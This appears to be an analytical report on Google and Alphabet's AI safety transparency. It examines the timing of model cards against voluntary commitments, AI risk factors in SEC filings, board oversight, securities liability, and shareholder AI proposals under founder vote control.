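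1. **The White House, July 2023.** Google agreed to publish a report for every major public release of a model more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were to include safety evaluations, significant limitations and the results of adversarial testing.
2. **The G7 code, October 2023.** Google committed to reporting publicly what its advanced systems can do, where they fall short, and which uses are appropriate.
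3. **The Seoul summit, May 2024.** Google promised to be open about how it carried out its safety commitments, and to explain what part governments and other outsiders played in assessing its models. Companies could withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

The spokesperson also did not answer when Fortune asked whether the British or American government's AI safety institute had tested the model. Nolan and Kahn saw this as a possible further breach of Google's Seoul promise to explain governments' role in assessing its models. Google had let the British institute test earlier Gemini models.

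Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in mid-April, about three weeks after releasing the model. Fortune reported that an AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome". In a version updated on May 9, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google said it would publish a detailed technical report only after making the 2.5 series "generally available".

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments.

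None of the commitments, as Nolan and Kahn quote them, sets a deadline, so Google can reasonably argue that publishing a report three weeks late does not break them. Google also called this version of the model a preview, and the company seems to expect less documentation for early versions. Google DeepMind's model card index has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and a footnote explains that Google released that model "as an experimental model only".

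But the public could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro, and anyone could misuse it whether Google called it a preview or a finished product. The White House commitment covered public releases, and the passage Fortune described had no exception for previews. Google's reply also undermines the best practical excuse for the delay, because if Google had finished testing before the release, it already had the main results and only needed to write them up.

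Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Fortune that nobody would put a car or a plane on the market and look into its safety afterwards. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Google said it had looked into safety first. A closer comparison is a carmaker that runs its crash tests but sells the car for three weeks before publishing the results. Buyers could reasonably object to that delay, even if the car turned out to be safe.

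Other companies also fell behind. OpenAI had published the safety document for its Deep Research model weeks after releasing it, and critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 too short. Competition is therefore a more likely cause of Google's delay than something particular it had to hide. The pattern also suggests that voluntary promises were not enough to hold any of these companies to a timetable. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Fortune that lawmakers would need to impose clear transparency requirements if companies kept falling short.

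Google filed its OECD submission within two weeks of the Fortune article. The OECD asked how Google's public reports reflect significant new releases. Google pointed to its annual reports and cited the technical report for Gemini 1.5, a model from the year before, as an example. It did not mention Gemini 2.5 Pro or any deadline for documenting a new model.

### Publication timing since spring 2025

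Google's timing has mostly improved. The table compares the release dates of five models with the dates of their main safety documents.

| Model | Limited early release | Public release | Safety documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | March 25, 2025 | First card in mid-April |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Trusted testers, announced in May 2025 | August 1, 2025 | Card dated August 1 |
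| Gemini 3 Pro | None | November 18, 2025 | Card dated November 18; frontier safety report the same month |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 30, 2026 | October 13, 2026 | Card dated October 13; safety report in October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 28, 2026 | November 10, 2026 | No card in Google DeepMind's index on November 23 |

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) and its card for Gemini 3 Pro are each dated the day the model was publicly released. Google also presented its frontier safety report on Gemini 3 Pro as accompanying the launch. Readers therefore had far more information about severe risks from Gemini 3 Pro than users of Gemini 2.5 Pro had about that model in its first three weeks.

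Google appears to have timed its Gemini 4 Argon documents to the public release rather than the first release outside the company. The card is dated the day of the public release, but a limited group of testers already had access on September 30, according to *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026).

This kind of gap is easier to defend than the one in 2025 because Google can brief a few hundred vetted organizations privately, and results from an early test version may be out of date by the time the public gets the model. But the early users had Argon without its usual cyber safeguards, so people outside the program also had reason to ask how dangerous it was.

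Gemini 4 Carbon appears to be the exception to the improvement. Kavukcuoglu announced it on October 28 and advertised its "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" abilities. Google first gave it only to selected cybersecurity defenders and said it would use their feedback to improve the model's safeguards (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). On November 10, Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Google DeepMind's index still had no card for Carbon on November 23.

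A missing entry doesn't prove that Google published nothing, since it may have put the documents elsewhere or been slow to update the page. Google may also have treated Carbon as a new version of Argon and relied on the older model's results, as the FSF sometimes allows. It did that with Gemini 3.8 Flash, but published a card saying so. An explanation matters more for Carbon, because Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the critical level for cyber risk, and it promotes Carbon as better at cybersecurity.

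The index is also a poor record of whether Google published on time, because for most cards it gives the date of the last update rather than the date of first publication. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro is dated June 27, 2025, so someone who looked only at the index might think the first card came three months after the release, or might not realize it was late at all. Google could fix this by adding each card's original publication date.

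## What Alphabet tells investors about AI risk

Google decides what goes into its model cards and annual progress reports, but US securities law sets many of the subjects that its parent company, Alphabet, must cover when it reports to investors. A misleading statement to investors can lead to a lawsuit. Alphabet has warned investors about AI since 2019, and the warnings have grown much longer. They are mostly about lawsuits, fines and lost customers, and they don't mention the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF).

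### What a securities filing must contain

A company with publicly traded shares files an annual report, called a 10-K, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It files a shorter update, the 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters. The 10-K must include "risk factors", the material factors that make an investment in the company's shares speculative or risky. The 10-Q must include any material changes to them.

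The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important, or would think it significantly changed the "total mix" of available information. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the court added that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both how likely it is and how much it would matter, so a small chance of a ruinous loss can be material.

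The investor in this test cares about the value of the shares, so harm to other people counts only if it could cost the company money, for example through a lawsuit, a fine or a lost customer.

Risk factors tend to be cautious and general, partly because they protect the company. Under a 1995 law, a company has some protection from lawsuits over a wrong forecast if it gave meaningful warnings alongside the forecast. Its lawyers therefore have good reason to mention many dangers but little reason to estimate how likely each one is. A precise warning could also help competitors or people who want to sue.

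The SEC has tried to discourage long, generic risk disclosures. Since 2020, companies have had to put risks that could apply to any business under a separate heading at the end, and add a summary if the risk factors run to more than 15 pages. Alphabet's latest risk factors run to just under 15 pages, so they don't require a summary.

### How AI entered Alphabet's risk factors

Alphabet began warning investors about its own AI in its 10-K for 2018, filed eight months after Google published the AI Principles. It wrote that products using AI could raise ethical, technological and legal problems, which might damage its brands and reduce demand. The warning was one sentence in a longer passage about investing in new businesses.

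Alphabet's 10-K for 2023, the first after Google launched the Bard chatbot, had a separate risk factor for AI, covering reputational harm and legal liability. The *Form 10-K* for 2025, filed in February 2026, includes both warnings. It also mentions AI in the risk factors on advertising, competition, energy, cyberattacks, privacy, copyright and regulation.

Many of the AI risks Alphabet describes to investors are financial. torre.news' *Alphabet calls out new AI-related risks* (2026) reported that the year's new warnings included AI's potential impact on advertising, which brought in more than 70% of Alphabet's revenue in 2025. Alphabet also warns that an industry downturn could leave it with computing capacity it cannot easily use.

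### What the 2026 filings cover

In its risk factor on AI, Alphabet lists harmful content, inaccuracies, discrimination, defamation, copyright and privacy problems, cybersecurity and the protection of minors. It warns that these could lead to regulatory action, legal liability and damage to its brands, and admits that it may not find or fix every problem before it arises.

In its broadest sentence on AI risk, Alphabet warns investors that "unintended consequences, uses, or customization" of its AI tools could harm human rights, privacy, employment or "other social concerns". An investor reading that list would be unlikely to think of a bioweapon made with Gemini's help, though that would be an unintended use.

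Alphabet raises misuse more directly in a risk factor about spam and other bad content on its platforms, where it warns that AI could create more opportunities for abuse. It also warns that AI features may be open to unanticipated security threats, and that attackers may use AI to impersonate its senior managers.

Alphabet is more specific about regulation. It describes the EU's AI Act and notes that US state legislatures considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025. It also says that California's SB 53 and a similar New York law impose safety and reporting obligations on developers of frontier models.

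The table shows whether four terms from Google's frontier safety work appear in the business, risk factors and cybersecurity sections of the 10-K, or in the risk factors of the 10-Q for the second quarter of 2026.

| Term | Does it appear? | Closest wording in the 10-K |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Safety Framework | No | "Guided by our AI principles", in a description of the business |
| Critical capabilities | No | "Developing frontier generative AI models", in a warning about competition |
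| Loss of control | No | "Unintended consequences" of AI tools |
| Catastrophic misuse | No | "Increased potential for misuse and abuse", in a warning about bad content |

These passages mention that California regulates frontier models, but not that Google has its own rules, which could delay a major product and so affect revenue as well as public safety.

Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter lists every material change to the risk factors since the 10-K. The changes concern investment, financing, privacy law, dividends and share repurchases, and how selling up to $40 billion of new stock could affect existing shareholders. Alphabet added warnings about supplying its AI chips to customers and guaranteeing other companies' data center projects, but did not change the risk factor on AI harm.

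Between the two filings, Google published version 3.1 of the FSF and agreed to supply Gemini for classified military work, which led to protests and resignations. Alphabet added no risk factor about either. It could argue that its existing warnings were broad enough, since the 10-K mentions ethical problems with AI, extra risks from public-sector customers and competition for AI talent.

Alphabet also describes AI harm more hypothetically than security breaches. It tells investors that breaches "have occurred in the past", but in the AI risk factor it writes only that its products "may give rise to" problems such as inaccuracies, although Google had publicly discussed mistakes in its AI Overviews in May 2024.

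### A cyberattack as harm to the company and harm to society

Alphabet warns in the 10-K that AI could make cyberattacks worse, especially when it is "exploited by third parties to breach our or other parties' systems". The FSF's cyber Critical Capability Level (CCL) also concerns attackers who use AI, but focuses on harm to society rather than Alphabet's losses.

| Event | What matters in the 10-K | What matters under the FSF |
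|---|---|---|
| Criminals use Gemini to shut down a hospital network | Lawsuits, investigations and damage to Google's brand | Harm to patients and the public |
| Criminals use a competitor's model to steal data from Google's customers | Lost customers, legal claims and fines | Nothing directly, because the model isn't Google's |
| Spies steal the weights of a Gemini model at the cyber CCL | A lost trade secret and a weaker competitive position | A dangerous model without its safeguards |
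| Google delays a model to improve its cyber safeguards | Customers may go to a faster competitor | The public is safer while Google improves them |

Suppose the hospital attack delays hundreds of operations and several patients die. If investigators never find out which model the criminals used, Alphabet might lose nothing. The attack would still be the kind of harm that Google wrote the cyber threshold to prevent.

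Alphabet is so large that an attack could devastate a town and still cost the company much less than a common threshold for materiality. Accountants often start from a rule of thumb of 5% when they judge whether an error in a company's accounts is material, although SEC staff warn against relying on it alone. Alphabet's operating income was $40.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so 5% would be about $2 billion.

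The two systems also differ in who decides what is serious. When someone breaches Alphabet's security, the company's incident teams escalate anything that might be material, and senior management makes the final call after consulting outside lawyers. Alphabet then has four business days to disclose a material incident to the SEC. The theft of Gemini's weights could lead to such a disclosure, but a test result showing that Gemini had reached the cyber CCL could not, because it would not involve a security breach.

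### Whether the finding on Gemini 4 Argon was material

In October 2026, Google DeepMind published its report on Gemini 4 Argon. Google could not rule out that the model had reached the cyber and biological critical capability levels (CCLs). Investors arguably needed to know this.

It starts with the test from *Basic*. The chance that someone will use Argon in a catastrophic attack may be small, but the cost to Alphabet could be enormous. According to the 10-K, all 15 of Google's products with at least half a billion users run on Gemini models, so an order to withdraw a model could affect much of the business. Such an order is a real possibility, since the US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models in June. Google could limit the damage by switching its products to an older Gemini model, but it might lose customers who were paying for the best one.

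Reaching a CCL also burdens Google before anyone misuses the model. Google may have to strengthen security or delay access, as it did when it kept Argon from most customers for 13 days.

The case against materiality is that these costs were small and the finding was already public. A two-week delay to one model matters little to a company that took in about $1.3 billion a day in the second quarter. Google had also judged the remaining risk acceptable before it released the model.

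Investors could also have found the information on Google's blog, where Dragan and Popa wrote about Argon's safety. Alphabet names the blog in its filings as a place where it shares news. The contents of its websites are not legally part of the filings, but they belong to the "total mix" of information. An attentive investor might have learned nothing new if Alphabet had repeated the finding in a 10-Q.

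Some investors might even have welcomed it, since Google sold Argon partly on its skill at finding security flaws.

On October 28, two weeks after Argon's public release, Alphabet's shares fell in after-hours trading because revenue had missed expectations (ABC News, *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*, 2026). Alphabet's 10-Q for that quarter lists $1.08 trillion of commitments stretching past 2031 (Rijo, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, 2026). The fall shows how quickly investors react to revenue, but one fall can't show that they don't care about safety.

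The Argon finding was probably not material by itself once Google had published it. There is a stronger case for Alphabet to add a general risk factor, warning investors that Google may have to delay, restrict or withdraw a model because of severe risks, and that its safeguards might fail. This would add information missing from the current warnings without requiring a new disclosure for every test result. A particular finding would be much more likely to be material if it kept a flagship model off the market for months, or if Google had hidden it.

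### The board committee that oversees these risks

Alphabet's board has had a separate Risk and Compliance Committee since October 2025. The audit committee previously handled that work. Alphabet agreed to create the new committee to settle a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf. Two Michigan pension funds led the suit, accusing Alphabet's leaders of exposing the company to antitrust liability. In the 2025 settlement, Alphabet also agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance.

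Under its charter, Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee oversees legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, as well as compliance with the law. It must meet at least four times a year. It can investigate any matter it considers necessary, with full access to Alphabet's records and employees, and can hire its own advisers at the company's expense.

The committee also reviews what Alphabet tells investors about these risks, including in the 10-K, so it had a chance to consider whether the February 2026 risk factors should mention severe harm from frontier models. The committee's charter doesn't mention AI, but the board can assign the committee other subjects.

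All three members are independent directors. The chair, Roger Ferguson, is chief investment officer of Red Cell Partners. Marty Chávez is a partner at the investment firm Sixth Street, and Robin Washington is president and chief operating and financial officer of the software company Salesforce. They have experience with large organizations and financial risk, but they would probably need outside advice to judge a dispute over whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

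Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), which it sends shareholders before they vote, says the whole board oversees responsible AI development. John Hennessy, the board's chair, writes that the committee changes strengthen risk management as directors consider "the unique issues posed by emerging technology". The full board therefore appears to oversee AI, with the new committee covering the legal, reputational and operational risks. The Audit Committee remains responsible for financial risks and the reliability of Alphabet's infrastructure.

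Alphabet's *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024) described the board's oversight of AI as "guided by the AI Principles" and mentioned regular reports from what was then the Audit and Compliance Committee. Hennessy's 2026 letter instead describes a "multi-layered approach" to responsible AI and does not mention the principles.

It is unclear how a finding like the one on Argon would reach the directors. Managers responsible for risk can contact the Risk and Compliance Committee at any time, and the committee can ask them for reports. But the committee's charter does not require Google to tell it when a model reaches a CCL, and the FSF does not mention the committee. Some directors may also hear about such risks on the AGI Futures Council, which has only an advisory role.

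The reporting route to the board is clearer for cybersecurity. Alphabet tells investors that senior management regularly discusses cyber threats with the committee, which reports its findings to the full board as appropriate. An internal audit team independently tests the company's security controls. Google could oversee frontier risks the same way, with internal auditors checking whether staff had written a safety case when the FSF required one.

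The directors have a legal reason to want this information. Alphabet is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor a company's central risks and respond to warning signs. Shareholders who sue directors for failing to do this rarely win, but they would have a much stronger claim if board minutes showed that directors had learned of a dangerous model with weak safeguards and done nothing.

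### What executives say on earnings calls

After each quarter, Alphabet's executives present its results on a call and answer questions from financial analysts. The calls start with a legal warning. On the *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, Jim Friedland, the head of investor relations, told listeners that actual results could differ materially from forecasts and referred them to the risk factors.

When Alphabet has discussed AI safety with investors, it has mainly offered reassurance. On the April 2023 earnings call, a month after Bard's launch, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that the AI Principles remained at the core of the company's work, and gave the example of a tool that helps reduce toxic text in a language model's training data. The tool is a real safeguard, but it addresses offensive output rather than severe misuse.

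The calls are mainly about growth. Pichai (2026) began the *Q2 2026 earnings call* by reporting a 24% rise in Alphabet's revenue and an 82% rise at Google Cloud, which he attributed to strong demand for AI. Investors join these calls to hear about results, so a short statement on safety doesn't show that management neglects it, but the calls are also a poor source of evidence that Google is following the FSF.

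### When a safety claim could mislead investors

Shareholders can sue a company for securities fraud over a false or misleading statement in a filing, on a call or on its website. They have to show that the statement was material, that the company made it knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money because of it. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that a company's failure to disclose something supports this kind of private claim only if the omission makes another statement misleading.

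Alphabet has already faced consequences for such a mistake. In March 2018, Google found a flaw in its social network Google+ that had exposed private data from hundreds of thousands of accounts to outside developers. An internal memo warned that disclosing the flaw would attract regulators' attention. Alphabet reported no material changes to its risk factors in its next two 10-Qs, and the public learned of the flaw from the press that October.

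In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue over those two 10-Qs, because a warning that something might happen can mislead people if it already has. The court rejected claims based on vaguer assurances. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

The same reasoning could apply to the theft of a frontier model. If criminals stole Gemini's weights and Alphabet still described theft only as a possibility, its next 10-Q could mislead investors. Alphabet is less likely to be liable for leaving the FSF out of its risk factors, because it has made no statement there about severe risks that the omission would turn into a half-truth.

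Google's other safety statements carry different amounts of legal risk. In the 10-K, Alphabet says it aims to build "the most advanced, safe, and responsible AI", which a court would probably treat as an aspiration. Google's description of Gemini 3 as its "most secure model yet" is more definite, because someone could compare its test results with those of older models. The claim in Google's 2026 progress report that outside scrutiny "validates" its models' adherence to the safety practices in the FSF carries the most risk. If Google had skipped a required safety case and managers knew it, that claim could be misleading. Shareholders would still have to prove that the claim mattered to them and that they lost money when the truth came out.

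Regulators can also act against false claims about AI. In 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for saying they used AI in ways they did not. Those cases concerned exaggerated capabilities, but a company that claimed to have a safeguard it lacked could face a similar charge.

California's SB 53 applies more directly because it prohibits large AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about their compliance with their own frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The state does not have to prove that any investor lost money, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or little more than a minute of Alphabet's revenue.

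Liability for false statements gives companies a reason to keep their safety claims vague or to make fewer of them. SB 53 makes that harder, because it also requires large developers to publish a framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Securities law requires neither unless investors would consider the information important.

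## Shareholder proposals on AI and the arithmetic of founder control

Alphabet shareholders can put a request about AI on the ballot at the annual meeting. This costs very little, while suing over a misleading statement is expensive and possible only after the statement has cost them money. Shareholders put more than a dozen such requests to a vote between 2023 and 2026, and all of them failed. They had almost no chance of passing because Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control more than half of Alphabet's votes.

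### How a shareholder proposal works

Under an SEC regulation called Rule 14a-8, a company must print a qualifying shareholder's proposal in its proxy statement and put it to a vote. The shareholder must have held at least $2,000 of the company's voting shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one year, and the proposal may not exceed 500 words. Fewer than ten Alphabet shares, held for three years, would be enough. Alphabet (2025) set December 26, 2025, as the deadline for submitting proposals for its June 2026 meeting.

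Shareholders can also raise a matter at the meeting without getting it into the proxy statement, but few investors will then support it. In 2025 one shareholder did this with a proposal about preloading AI apps on Android phones. It got 342 votes for and 12.5 billion against, according to Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2025).

A company may exclude a proposal on any of 13 grounds. The most important one for AI proposals is that the proposal concerns ordinary business, such as when to launch a product. A company can also argue that it has already done what the filer wants, or that shareholders recently rejected the same idea by a wide margin. Companies used to ask the SEC's staff for a "no-action letter", a statement that the staff would not recommend enforcement if the company excluded the proposal. The filer could send the staff a rebuttal.

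The SEC's staff twice made it easier for companies to exclude shareholder proposals in 2025. In February they withdrew guidance from 2021 that had favored proposals on broad social issues, and went back to asking whether an issue was significant for the particular company. In November they announced that they would stop reviewing most exclusions from October 2025 to September 2026. A company still had to notify the SEC and the filer. But if it stated that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion, the staff would not object, and a filer who disagreed would have to go to court. The staff would still review claims that a proposal was improper under state law.

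Alphabet's 2026 proxy statement had ten shareholder proposals, down from twelve in 2025, and half of the ten dealt with AI or user data. AI proposals therefore still reached the ballot under the new process, though these numbers don't show whether Alphabet excluded other proposals.

Almost all proposals are advisory. Delaware law gives the board the power to manage the company, so a proposal ordering the directors to publish a report or stop a product could be improper under state law. Filers therefore word their proposals as requests. The board could still refuse if a majority voted in favor, although at most companies directors who refused would risk losing votes at the next election.

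### Who holds Alphabet's votes

Alphabet has three classes of shares. The table gives the numbers for April 6, 2026, the date that determined who could vote at that year's meeting.

| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.82 billion | 1 | 41.1% |
| B | 0.84 billion | 10 | 58.9% |
| C | 5.46 billion | 0 | 0% |

According to Alphabet, Page held 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%, for a combined 52.7%. All directors and executive officers as a group held 54.3%. BlackRock, the largest outside holder in the company's table, had 2.5%.

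Google pays its employees partly in Class C shares, which carry no votes. An engineer who objects to Google's military contracts may therefore own a valuable stake in Alphabet but be unable to vote on shareholder proposals. Someone who owns only Class C shares can't file a proposal either, because Rule 14a-8 requires the filer to own voting shares.

The board argues that this structure "insulates us from short-term pressures" and lets managers take risks that pay off over many years. That could be good for safety, because impatient investors could not outvote Page and Brin if the two founders wanted to hold back a dangerous model for a year. But the founders could also overrule investors who thought a release was reckless, so the safety benefit depends on what Page and Brin want.

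Critics have proposed that Alphabet give every share one vote. In the 2026 proposal, reproduced by PRI, a network of responsible investors, in *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, they suggest phasing out the ten-vote shares within seven years. In an earlier version, they pointed out that insiders' votes had pushed through the creation of Class C shares even though most shareholders opposed it.

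### Adjusting a vote for founder control

The official result of an Alphabet vote mixes the founders' votes with everyone else's. A short calculation can separate them approximately.

Let F be the fraction of the votes that insiders hold, and suppose they all vote against a proposal. Outsiders hold the remaining 1 − F. If a fraction x of the outside votes are in favor, total support s is:

s = x(1 − F)

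Outside support is therefore:

x = s / (1 − F)

If insiders hold 51% of the votes and oppose a proposal that gets 20% in total, then about 41% of outside votes (0.20 / 0.49) supported it. Even if every outsider voted in favor, the total would be 49% and the proposal would fail. With the founders' 2026 share of 52.7%, a proposal they oppose can get at most 47.3%.

This rests on several assumptions:

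- **The founders vote against.** Alphabet does not publish their votes or break the results down by class. Both men sit on the board that recommends rejecting these proposals, so the assumption is reasonable.
- **Everyone votes.** In practice many outsiders don't, which makes the founders' share of the votes counted larger than their share of the votes that exist. In 2026, 14.18 billion votes existed, but Alphabet counted only 12.37 billion on each shareholder proposal. The founders' 7.48 billion votes were 52.7% of the larger number and 60.5% of the smaller one. If they cast them all, unanimous outside support would have produced a total of only about 40%.
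- **Abstentions count as votes against.** This is Alphabet's own rule, and the percentages below follow it. PRI's *Report on Generative AI Misinformation/Disinformation Risks* leaves abstentions out and therefore gives a slightly higher figure for a 2024 vote, 17.61% instead of 17.57%.
- **Other insiders and employees count as outsiders.** Employees' Class C shares don't affect the result, but some employees also own Class A shares. People other than the founders hold about 88 million Class B shares, worth 880 million votes, and some of them are directors or have long-standing ties to the company.

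The last assumption makes a large difference. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells data from securities filings, treats every Class B vote as an insider's vote against, which raises F to about 68% of the votes counted. The results on the equal-voting proposal fit this approach well. In 2026 the proposal drew 8.50 billion votes against, close to the 8.36 billion votes that Class B shares carry, and the two numbers were even closer in 2025. The simplest explanation is that nearly all Class B holders voted no and nearly everyone else voted yes, but Class B holders may be less united on other subjects.

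The 2024 proposal on AI misinformation, which got 17.6% of all votes, shows how much the choice matters. The formula gives outside support of 36% if F is 51%, and 44% if F is 60%. Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024), a press release from one of the proposal's co-filers, put outside support at 45.7% after excluding the founders and a small group of other insiders. Excluding all Class B votes gives about 54%, assuming there were as many of those shares in 2024 as in 2025. Whether most outside votes supported the proposal therefore depends on which shares are excluded.

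### The AI proposals and their results

The table lists the AI proposals from 2023 to 2026 and closely related ones on algorithms and user data. The vote counts come from the 2025 filing, Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2024), Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023) and the data company's analysis of the 2026 meeting. The 2023 summary omits the filers and the board's replies, so those cells have a dash. SHARE is the Shareholder Association for Research and Education, which filed for the United Church of Canada's pension plan.

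The last column uses an F of 60% for every year, which multiplies the official result by two and a half.

| Year | Lead filer | Request | Board's main reply | Votes in favor | Estimated outside support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | — | Human rights assessment of targeted advertising | — | 17.8% | 44% |
| 2023 | — | Disclosures about algorithms | — | 17.0% | 42% |
| 2024 | Trillium ESG Global Equity Fund | Make the audit committee responsible for AI and for full implementation of the AI Principles | The board and the committee already oversee AI | 7.4% | 18% |
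| 2024 | Arjuna Capital | Yearly report on misinformation from generative AI | The AI Principles, product policies and testing address it | 17.6% | 44% |
| 2024 | SHARE | Independent human rights assessment of AI-driven targeted advertising | Human rights oversight is effective and privacy technology is improving | 18.5% | 46% |
| 2025 | Zevin Asset Management | Independent report on how Alphabet checks military, surveillance and censorship uses in conflict areas | The Human Rights Program and the AI Principles cover this work | 4.5% | 11% |
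| 2025 | Inspire Investing | Report on AI bias against religious or political views | Model cards and progress reports address it | 0.5% | 1% |
| 2025 | National Legal and Policy Center | Yearly report on improper use of outside data in AI | Data governance and SAIF address it | 12.3% | 31% |
| 2025 | SHARE | Targeted advertising assessment again | The Human Rights Program and privacy policies are adequate | 14.3% | 36% |
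| 2026 | Inspire Investing | Report on water use in AI development | Sustainability reports cover it | 1.5% | 4% |
| 2026 | Zevin Asset Management | Report on how weak data governance could enable surveillance, profiling and targeting | SAIF, privacy controls and existing reports cover it | 6.0% | 15% |
| 2026 | SHARE | Add AI and its human rights risks to the audit committee's charter | The full board oversees AI, with help from its committees | 3.7% | 9% |
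| 2026 | Vancity Investment Management | Outside assessment of ways to reduce AI falsehoods | Testing, filters and watermarks address it | 9.3% | 23% |
| 2026 | National Legal and Policy Center | Data report again | Same reply in substance | 12.2% | 31% |

Founder control does not explain all of these defeats. On this estimate, most outside votes went against every proposal in the table. The best-supported proposals from 2023 and 2024 exceed 50% support only if all Class B votes are excluded.

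The 2025 proposal for a report on military and surveillance uses also lost badly among outside shareholders, with an estimated 89% of their votes not supporting it. Zevin wanted to know how Alphabet assesses customers for such uses, and cited examples including surveillance on the US-Mexico border and Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Employees later asked the same question about Gemini at the Pentagon.

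Support for some requests has also fallen. The misinformation proposal got about half as much support in 2026 as a similar one had in 2024. However, Vancity wanted the board to hire an outside assessor in 2026, while Arjuna had wanted a report from the board itself in 2024, so some investors may have objected to the method. The data proposal is a better comparison because the same group filed almost the same text twice, and its support barely changed.

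### Whether any proposal addressed severe risks

None of the proposals from 2024 to 2026 names the FSF. Google published the first version three weeks after Alphabet's 2024 proxy statement, too late for that year's filers to mention it, but filers could have named it for the 2025 and 2026 meetings.

Some filers used alarming language about false information. In its 2024 proposal, Arjuna accused the company of developing AI "without addressing the existential threats posed by the technology". In 2026, Vancity quoted a reviewer's warning that Google's Veo 3 video model could create disinformation "on a catastrophic scale". Neither filer asked about biological weapons, major cyberattacks or a model that escapes human control.

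The board did not mention the FSF in its replies to the 2025 and 2026 AI proposals either. It cited the AI Principles, SAIF, model cards and the annual progress reports. SHARE's 2026 request for board oversight covered how Alphabet implements its policies on developing and deploying AI, so the board could naturally have mentioned the FSF in its reply. It instead described its directors' expertise and how its committees divide the work.

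The votes are therefore no evidence of what investors think about Google's frontier commitments. An investor who voted against a report on targeted advertising might well support one on safety cases.

### The case that these proposals are futile

AI proposals are arguably futile. One cannot pass unless Page or Brin supports it or doesn't vote, and the board could ignore it if it did pass. The directors know this when they write their replies, so they have little reason to concede anything.

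Founder control also makes it harder for shareholders to resubmit a proposal. Under Rule 14a-8, a company may exclude a proposal on a subject that shareholders have voted on recently if the latest vote drew less than 5% support after one vote in the past five years, 15% after two, or 25% after three or more. The SEC applies these thresholds to all votes for and against, including the founders'. If the founders cast 60% of those votes, all against, a proposal needs about 12.5% of outside votes to qualify for resubmission after the first vote, 37.5% after the second, and 62.5% after the third and any later vote. Alphabet could therefore exclude a proposal after its third defeat even if half of the outside votes supported it every year.

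This may already have affected the targeted advertising proposal. By 2025 shareholders had voted on it three years in a row, and its last result was well below 25%. It was not on the 2026 ballot, and SHARE filed the proposal on board oversight instead. The data proposal could be affected next. According to the analysis of the 2026 meeting, it should qualify again in 2027, but the threshold after two votes is 15%, and it got about 12%.

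Supporters have three replies to the charge of futility.

Directors can still learn what investors want from a proposal that fails. Jessica Dheere of Open MIC argued after the 2024 votes that shareholders were "questioning the speed and scale" of the companies' commitment to generative AI. A similar proposal at Meta, whose founder also controls the vote, won 56.3% of the independent vote by Open MIC's count.

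Alphabet doesn't publish how outsiders voted, so each side can choose the estimate it prefers. Publishing the breakdown would make outside shareholders' views clearer, and Alphabet could do it without giving up any control. One shareholder asked for this for votes on executive pay, in a proposal listed by ICCR, a coalition of religious and other investors, and called the current results "somewhat meaningless".

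A filer may withdraw a proposal if the company agrees to some of what the filer wants. These agreements don't appear in the vote counts, so a list of defeats makes proposals look less useful than they are. In its reply to a proposal on targeted advertising, Alphabet (2024) says it had discussed its privacy technology with the filer, which evidently wasn't satisfied. But companies usually bargain to avoid an embarrassing or losing vote. Alphabet has less reason to bargain because it can't lose, and since November 2025 it has also been easier to leave a proposal out of the proxy statement.

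Investors who can't pass a proposal can vote against the directors who oppose it. John Hennessy, the board's chair, was re-elected in 2025 with 83% of the votes. If all the Class B votes went to him, he received about 47% of the rest. The same calculation gives Page about 40%. At most companies, results like these would put a director's seat at risk, but both remained on the board.

There is no sign that AI caused the opposition. The analysis of the 2026 meeting found that opposition was generally stronger against directors who had served longer. Support for Hennessy rose slightly that year, and support for Page recovered to 98%.

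### What Alphabet did after the best-supported votes

If signalling works, Alphabet should have responded most to the proposals with the most outside support. The equal voting proposal is the hardest case for that view. It got about 31% of all votes in each of the four years, which implies that it won at least three-quarters of outside votes, and perhaps almost all of them in 2026. Alphabet still kept its share structure. However, this is also the request the founders have most reason to refuse, because they would be giving up their own power.

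An assessment of targeted advertising would have been a much smaller concession. An estimated 46% of outside votes supported one in 2024, but SHARE had to file the same request again in 2025. In its 2024 reply, the board told investors that responsibility for human rights was "specifically codified in the Audit Committee Charter". SHARE said in its 2026 proposal that Alphabet had removed this responsibility from its committee charters in October 2025. The board did not deny this, and answered that the broad categories in the charters still cover human rights.

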